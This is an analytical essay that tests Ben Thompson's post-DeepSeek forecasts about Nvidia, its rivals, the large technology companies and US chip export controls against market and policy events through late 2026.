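The causes are hard to separate because long reasoning and agents would have been too expensive for most customers at 2023 prices. A better test would track the use of a model of fixed ability as its price fell. The closest evidence is SemiAnalysis's finding that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold within months. But part of that growth was use that moved from DeepSeek's own service, which was losing share, and some probably moved from rival models. Events fit Thompson's forecast of higher use, but his explanation is plausible but unproven.

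### Rivals gained, mostly in ways Thompson did not expect

Thompson expected gains from optimization to help Nvidia's competitors, above all in inference. His two examples were running a model on a single AMD chip, which would avoid AMD's weakness in linking chips together, and using chips specialized for inference.

The AMD example does not work for the models he was writing about. At 8 bits per parameter, V3 and R1 each take up 671 gigabytes, and AMD's largest AI chip at the time had 256 gigabytes of memory, so running either model in full required at least three chips with fast links between them. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, now widely copied by other developers, also moves a lot of data between chips, which arguably made Nvidia's lead in linking them more valuable. The Primer Desk, a research newsletter, now considers the links between chips better protected from competition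 than CUDA.

AMD's shares still rose far more than Nvidia's. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips, in a deal for whole data centers rather than standalone processors. A year later AMD's shares stood at $620.68, about five times their price before the DeepSeek crash. Not all of AMD's gains came from inference in data centers. Its shares rose 8.4% on 1 December 2026 because Waymo ordered processors for its robotaxis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

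His second example was better. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a specialized inference chip built on an architecture it had acquired from the startup Groq. RDCO's *Jensen Huang and Andy Grove, Groq LPUs, Hotel California* (2026), a set of notes on one of Thompson's updates, explains how the work is divided. Nvidia's general-purpose Vera Rubin chips process the user's text in parallel and then handle attention, which needs a large memory for the stored keys and values. Groq's chips do the remaining calculations in each layer. A year earlier Huang had argued that one kind of chip was enough, and Thompson discussed his almost complete reversal on a podcast. In December 2026 Nvidia also announced a partnership with Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips. Thompson was right that specialized chips would become more valuable, but Nvidia has moved to capture part of the gain itself.

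The most serious competition came from Nvidia's own largest customers, which Thompson barely considered. Jeffrey Emanuel, an investor and programmer, discussed this threat in an essay that Willison (2025) summarized on the day of the crash in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. Emanuel pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple were all designing chips, and that Nvidia's margins gave them a strong incentive to. He also expected language models to help programmers move software off CUDA.

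Google's chips, called TPUs, are the furthest along. According to the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha's *nvidia and the hyperscalers high*, Google produces more than 3 million a year and has begun selling complete systems to other companies. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to 1 million TPUs, and in April 2026 it added about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027. Amazon's chip business includes general-purpose processors as well as its Trainium AI chips. According to AllMind, which publishes summaries of financial news, the business was earning at a rate of $20 billion a year in early 2026 and had $225 billion of commitments for Trainium. OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom.

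These are large businesses, but $20 billion is less than 5% of Nvidia's current annualized data center revenue. According to the article that AllMind summarizes, Nvidia has an estimated 81% of the market for AI data center chips. Its gross margin of nearly 75% also suggests that it faces little serious price competition. So far, the market has grown fast enough for both Nvidia and its rivals to increase their sales.

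Thompson has since become more interested in the threat from customers. In May 2026 he described Nvidia as "fighting commoditization" in its sales to hyperscalers, while it sells everyone else the complete system. He had applied the idea of commoditization to AI models in 2025, and it may fit chips too. By August he was worried that Nvidia was making the whole building boom riskier by finding new ways for its customers to raise money. Nvidia warned in its annual filing that those customers can mostly cancel or delay orders without penalty. If they lost financing, Nvidia's revenue could fall quickly, though for a different reason from the one Thompson gave in January 2025.

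### The ranking of the large technology companies

On the day of the crash, investors seem to have ranked these companies much as Thompson did. Apple's and Meta's shares rose, Amazon's barely moved, and Microsoft's and Alphabet's fell.

| Company | Thompson's forecast and reason | Outcome | Was the reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Biggest winner, because inference and training would cost less | Strong advertising, heavy spending, weak shares | Mostly no |
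| Amazon | Big winner, by serving other companies' open models | Faster cloud growth | Mostly no |
| Apple | Big winner, by running models on its devices | Strong sales and shares | Little evidence |
| Microsoft | Would spend less on data centers or serve far more use | Spent more and served more | Half |
| Google | Probably worse off, because of search and a smaller advantage from TPUs | Strong growth in search and cloud | No |

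Large technology companies increased their spending even as models became cheaper. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent a combined $175 billion or so on capital expenditure in 2024. At the start of 2026, they planned to spend between $490 billion and $520 billion that year. SiliconANGLE (2026) estimated that as much as 60% of the AI part of such spending went to Nvidia.

Thompson's forecast that Meta would be "the biggest winner of all" was a poor one, although Meta has gained from AI. He had argued that the cost of inference stood in Meta's way, but its capital expenditure rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, with $115 billion to $135 billion planned for 2026. AI did help its advertising business, and revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year before. But Llama 4, its open-weight model, disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent billions on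 recruiting researchers to catch up. By October 2026 its shares were only 11% above their price before the DeepSeek crash. Thompson himself found Meta's results in the summer of 2026 "a bit disappointing" and its promises about AI products more worrying.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 24% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 19% a year earlier. AWS offers other companies' open models, including DeepSeek's, but its largest AI customers are Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025. Amazon therefore owes much of its success to the companies that Thompson expected open models to undercut. Amazon still makes its own models too, and released an open-weight one called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

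Apple's shares rose 53% between the crash and October 2026. The shared memory that Thompson admired in its computers went up to 192 gigabytes, which was enough for the smaller distilled versions of R1 but not the full model. In March 2025 Apple released a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes for around $9,500, enough for R1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter (about 336 gigabytes). Hobbyists and programmers liked it, but Apple makes most of its money from iPhones, which sold well while its AI features were late. In January 2026 Apple turned to Google's Gemini models for the new Siri. Thompson's explanation in June 2026 was that Siri did not need to be state of the art, because a version that worked was good enough for consumers. That supports his broader view that distribution matters more than having the best model, and has little to do with memory.

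Thompson thought Microsoft might either spend less or see much higher use. Those two outcomes cover most of what could have happened, and the second came true. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $37.5 billion a year later, and growth at its cloud business, Azure, accelerated from 31% to 39%. At that rate, Microsoft takes about eight months to spend $100 billion, the sum Thompson thought it was wise not to commit to training data centers. Much of the new demand again came from a leading laboratory, OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future. In August 2026 Thompson praised Microsoft for a clear strategy and lower costs, so cheaper models may be helping it, but they have not made its data centers unnecessary.

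Thompson's forecast for Google was his clearest mistake. Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 and cloud revenue 48%, and Alphabet's shares rose about 65% over the year, more than those of any other company in the table. TPUs became a product that Anthropic and others wanted to use. Within two weeks of the article, though, Thompson wrote that investors' disappointment in Google was overwrought and that search was showing some positive results from AI. By June 2026 he read Google's sale of new shares to Berkshire Hathaway as a sign of far more demand. ChatGPT and its competitors may still draw people away from search, as he feared, but so far Google has put the same technology into its own results page and kept selling advertisements there.

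## Did US chip export controls work out as Thompson expected?

Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably used legal chips, and that US export controls had pushed it to become more efficient. He expected the controls to help the United States in the short term, because DeepSeek would be more effective with more computing power. In the long run, he expected them to create Chinese competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment. He also thought the United States had to choose between much wider controls and freer competition.

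In the same passage of Stratechery, Thompson argued that nobody can embargo software and knowhow, but that chips are physical objects and the United States is "justified in keeping them away from China". He worried more about the attitude behind the policy, which he saw as a focus on denying China existing inventions instead of making new ones.

### Were DeepSeek's chips legal?

The United States first restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia first responded with the A800, which Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, describes as an A100 with a third of its links disabled. The H800 followed in the spring of 2023. The US government banned its export to China that October, so Chinese companies could buy it legally for about seven months.

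Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published within days of Thompson's article, that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. That was more than a year after the US banned H800 exports to China, but the rules cover exporting chips, not using chips already in China. If DeepSeek bought its 2,048 H800s in mid-2023, they were legal. Thompson was probably right that V3 did not violate the ban, although his statement that it covered H100s "but not H800s" was 15 months out of date.

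It is less certain which other chips DeepSeek had and whether it obtained them legally. Amodei cited SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s (a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the H800 ban). The H20s were still legal, but any H100s must have been smuggled, because the United States had banned them since their release. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had fully complied with the controls. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. That September, in material published with the Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them for preliminary experiments. Its sister firm High-Flyer had bought thousands of A100s before the 2022 controls.

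In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, smuggled out of data centers in other countries. Nvidia called the method far-fetched. The official and the report's sources were anonymous, so neither account settles the matter, but Thompson's conclusion is much better supported for V3 and R1 than for DeepSeek's later models.

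### Did the controls make DeepSeek efficient?

Amodei denied it. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and benefits if Chinese companies have fewer chips, but his argument can be checked step by step. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of fixed ability by a factor of about 4 a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so by then a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was also somewhat worse, by an amount that he put at another factor of 2:

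4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper, with no unusual breakthrough

Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.576 million was a little under a fifth of that, which is within the trend. Amodei praised V3's engineering but concluded that the controls were "not the main factor" behind it. He wrote that DeepSeek, with 50,000 chips, was not much shorter of resources than American laboratories.

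The weak points are the factor of 4, which is Amodei's own guess, and the claim about resources. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money.

Without export controls, DeepSeek would probably still have built a mixture-of-experts model. Thompson's article mentions the belief that GPT-4 was one, with 16 experts, and OpenAI could buy any chip it wanted. V3's efficiency measures would also have been worthwhile on H100s, except those that compensated for slow links between chips. The main difference is that DeepSeek would probably have used more chips. The controls therefore probably explain some of the engineering and much of the small scale, which is a weaker claim than Thompson's.

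ICLE, an American research center for law and economics, agrees with Thompson that the controls spurred innovation. But it uses an example Thompson had already used, DeepSeek's assignment of 20 processing units on each chip to handle traffic between chips, so its agreement adds little independent support.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, offers a more useful analysis. It distinguishes two results of any gain in efficiency. The "access effect" lets a small developer reach an ability that used to require a large budget, and the "performance effect" lets a developer with many chips build something better than before. Suppose a new method halves the computation that training needs:

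2,000 chips do the work of 4,000

200,000 chips do the work of 400,000

The larger developer still has 100 times as much computing power as the smaller one, and the gap between them has doubled. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on their larger clusters. Even if the controls caused the innovations, that does not mean the controls failed. ChinaTalk adds that a shortage of chips limits how many users a company can serve and how much artificial training data it can generate.

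### From the diffusion rule to the rule of November 2026

Two weeks before Thompson's article, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights of some models. Thompson thought the rule's motive made sense but worried about its precedent and side effects. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

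In April 2025, the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration let sales resume in July and the next month agreed to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so Nvidia sold few.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200. Only approved customers could buy it, and the US government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, an analysis of the Chinese debate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decided on licenses case by case, as CSIS's *Export Controls* explains. But Chinese regulators discussed allowing only limited access, according to Trivium China's *China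 thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025). Soon afterwards QOSHE's *The US Is Selling H200 AI Chips to China* (2025) described China as restricting its own buyers even though China's own best chips were at least two generations behind.

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation as the H100 and H200, about 2% of its data center revenue. It then stopped shipping them, although it still had US permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, and its new chair said national security was changing the market.

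The day before, the government had filed a much broader rule. BIS (2026) described its purpose as stopping Chinese companies from using remotely, in other countries, the chips they could not import. Since 19 November exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Exporters anywhere also need one if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units, in which a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second is multiplied by the number of bits it works with. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been well above it:

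3.97 million trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 31.8 million units

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

Thompson had described the defensive option as "massively expanding the chip ban" and requiring permission for sales of chips and equipment. In December 2025 the United States seemed to be moving away from that option, but by December 2026 its policy closely resembled it. The government had also cut AI regulation at home, which Thompson had presented as part of the alternative, though a country can do both at once.

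### Chinese laboratories in November 2026

If controls help in the short term, Chinese developers should slow down when chips become harder to get, and there are early signs of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. The new rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent has delayed its next model, and that Alibaba does not expect its cloud business to return to its previous growth rate until 2028. The same month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described pressure on these firms from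 both the US government and American AI companies.

The new rule cannot have caused all of this, because it had been in force for only a week. One of The Business Times' sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on American laboratories' better defenses against distillation. Chinese companies are also still finding ways to make their models more efficient. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, it is a newer example of a Chinese company becoming more efficient under pressure, as Thompson saw DeepSeek do.

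Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). At the rate of progress METR measured, a model nine months behind the leader can manage tasks only about 18% as long as those the leader can. In January 2025, Amodei had put V3 seven to 10 months behind American models, so a nine-month gap would put China roughly where he thought it was before the panic over DeepSeek.

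### How many restricted chips reached China?

It is hard to judge what the controls achieved before November 2026, because large numbers of restricted chips seem to have got through. SemiAnalysis, in Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimated that Nvidia chips with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China despite the restrictions. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling:

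1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 750,000 chips

1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 1 million chips

The estimate comes from a private database that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders cannot check it fully. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives some of the supporting evidence. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

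The statistics don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and some of the gap may come from the H200s that Nvidia sold to China with a license. Still, the price is hard to explain without a lot of AI chips.

The estimate is also awkward for Amodei. He had argued that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, but that it would be hard to hide $10 billion of trade or physically smuggle a million chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has happened on close to that scale.

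A Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia without importing any, and SemiAnalysis's $11 billion figure doesn't include those chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A good Chinese model might therefore owe its quality to clever engineering, smuggled chips or rented ones, and its developer has reasons not to say which. Because China never faced strict controls, the success of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence that such controls would fail or that Chinese engineers can do without American chips.

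### Are the controls creating Chinese competitors?

Thompson's long-run prediction concerned chips and chipmaking equipment, where the American position was strongest. In December 2025 the White House seemed to accept part of it. Trump allowed H200 sales after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems that performed comparably, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).

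Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them in each system. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and does more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of early 2025, but SemiAnalysis found that it needs almost four times as much power. High power use is a smaller handicap in China than in America because China can build power stations quickly, as Thompson noted in February 2025.

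Volume is the larger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main Ascend model in 2026. Even that would be fewer than the number of restricted Nvidia chips implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate, and each Ascend chip is weaker. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but ran into technical failures, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. Moonshot would not expect its release schedule to double in length if it could buy enough Ascends instead.

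Chinese equipment is further behind. SMIC makes Ascend chips on a 7-nanometer process with mostly Western machines. Thompson thought SMIC could not advance much without a Chinese supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips, which the government hoped it would do by 2028. Reuters also reported that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

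These are the competitors Thompson warned about, at an early stage. It is less clear how much the controls created them. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Thompson wrote that China was already investing heavily in chips, so it would have had a domestic industry anyway. The controls probably made building that industry more urgent and gave it guaranteed customers. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) describe the same trade-off as Thompson did, in which the latest curbs reduce access to chips now but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Semafor judged after the H200 decision that controls had "undoubtedly helped" American AI, even if they had hastened China's independence. So far the short-term benefit is easier to see than the long-term harm, but two years is too short to test a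 forecast about an industry in which a new machine can take a decade or more to develop.

### Thompson's later views

A month after the DeepSeek article, Thompson, who already doubted the controls, proposed in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that China be allowed to buy Nvidia's best chips and that Huawei be allowed to have its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. He argued that Chinese companies would then stay with Nvidia's software instead of building a rival to it, and that China would depend on TSMC again, so an attack on Taiwan would do China more harm. He also feared that if the controls did work, China might move against Taiwan before American AI gave the United States a military advantage.

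But Thompson wanted the controls on chipmaking equipment to become much stricter. He accepted that this might create competing equipment makers, as he had warned in January, but thought it worth the risk. Soon afterwards he conceded on Stratechery that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake", and hoped that supporters of more controls would admit they could be wrong too.

Thompson agreed with the H200 decision, which a summary in Stratechery's *Trade* calls a return to longstanding US policy. He had expected access to better chips to weaken China's drive for independence, but Beijing responded by limiting purchases to protect that drive. The offer may have come too late, since China had already lived with the controls for three years, or Beijing may have wanted independence whatever Washington did.

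In *Obituaries*, published the day the government filed its new rule, Thompson criticized Nvidia for doing the bare minimum to follow the letter of the controls and "never the spirit". He noted that remote access to chips was legal and that supporters of the controls wanted to close that loophole.

Besides making forecasts, Thompson urged American companies to stop campaigning for AI regulation, and he described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as OpenAI's greatest crime. President Trump had revoked the order a week before the article appeared, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI asked Washington for relief from state laws, while Anthropic supported a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans.
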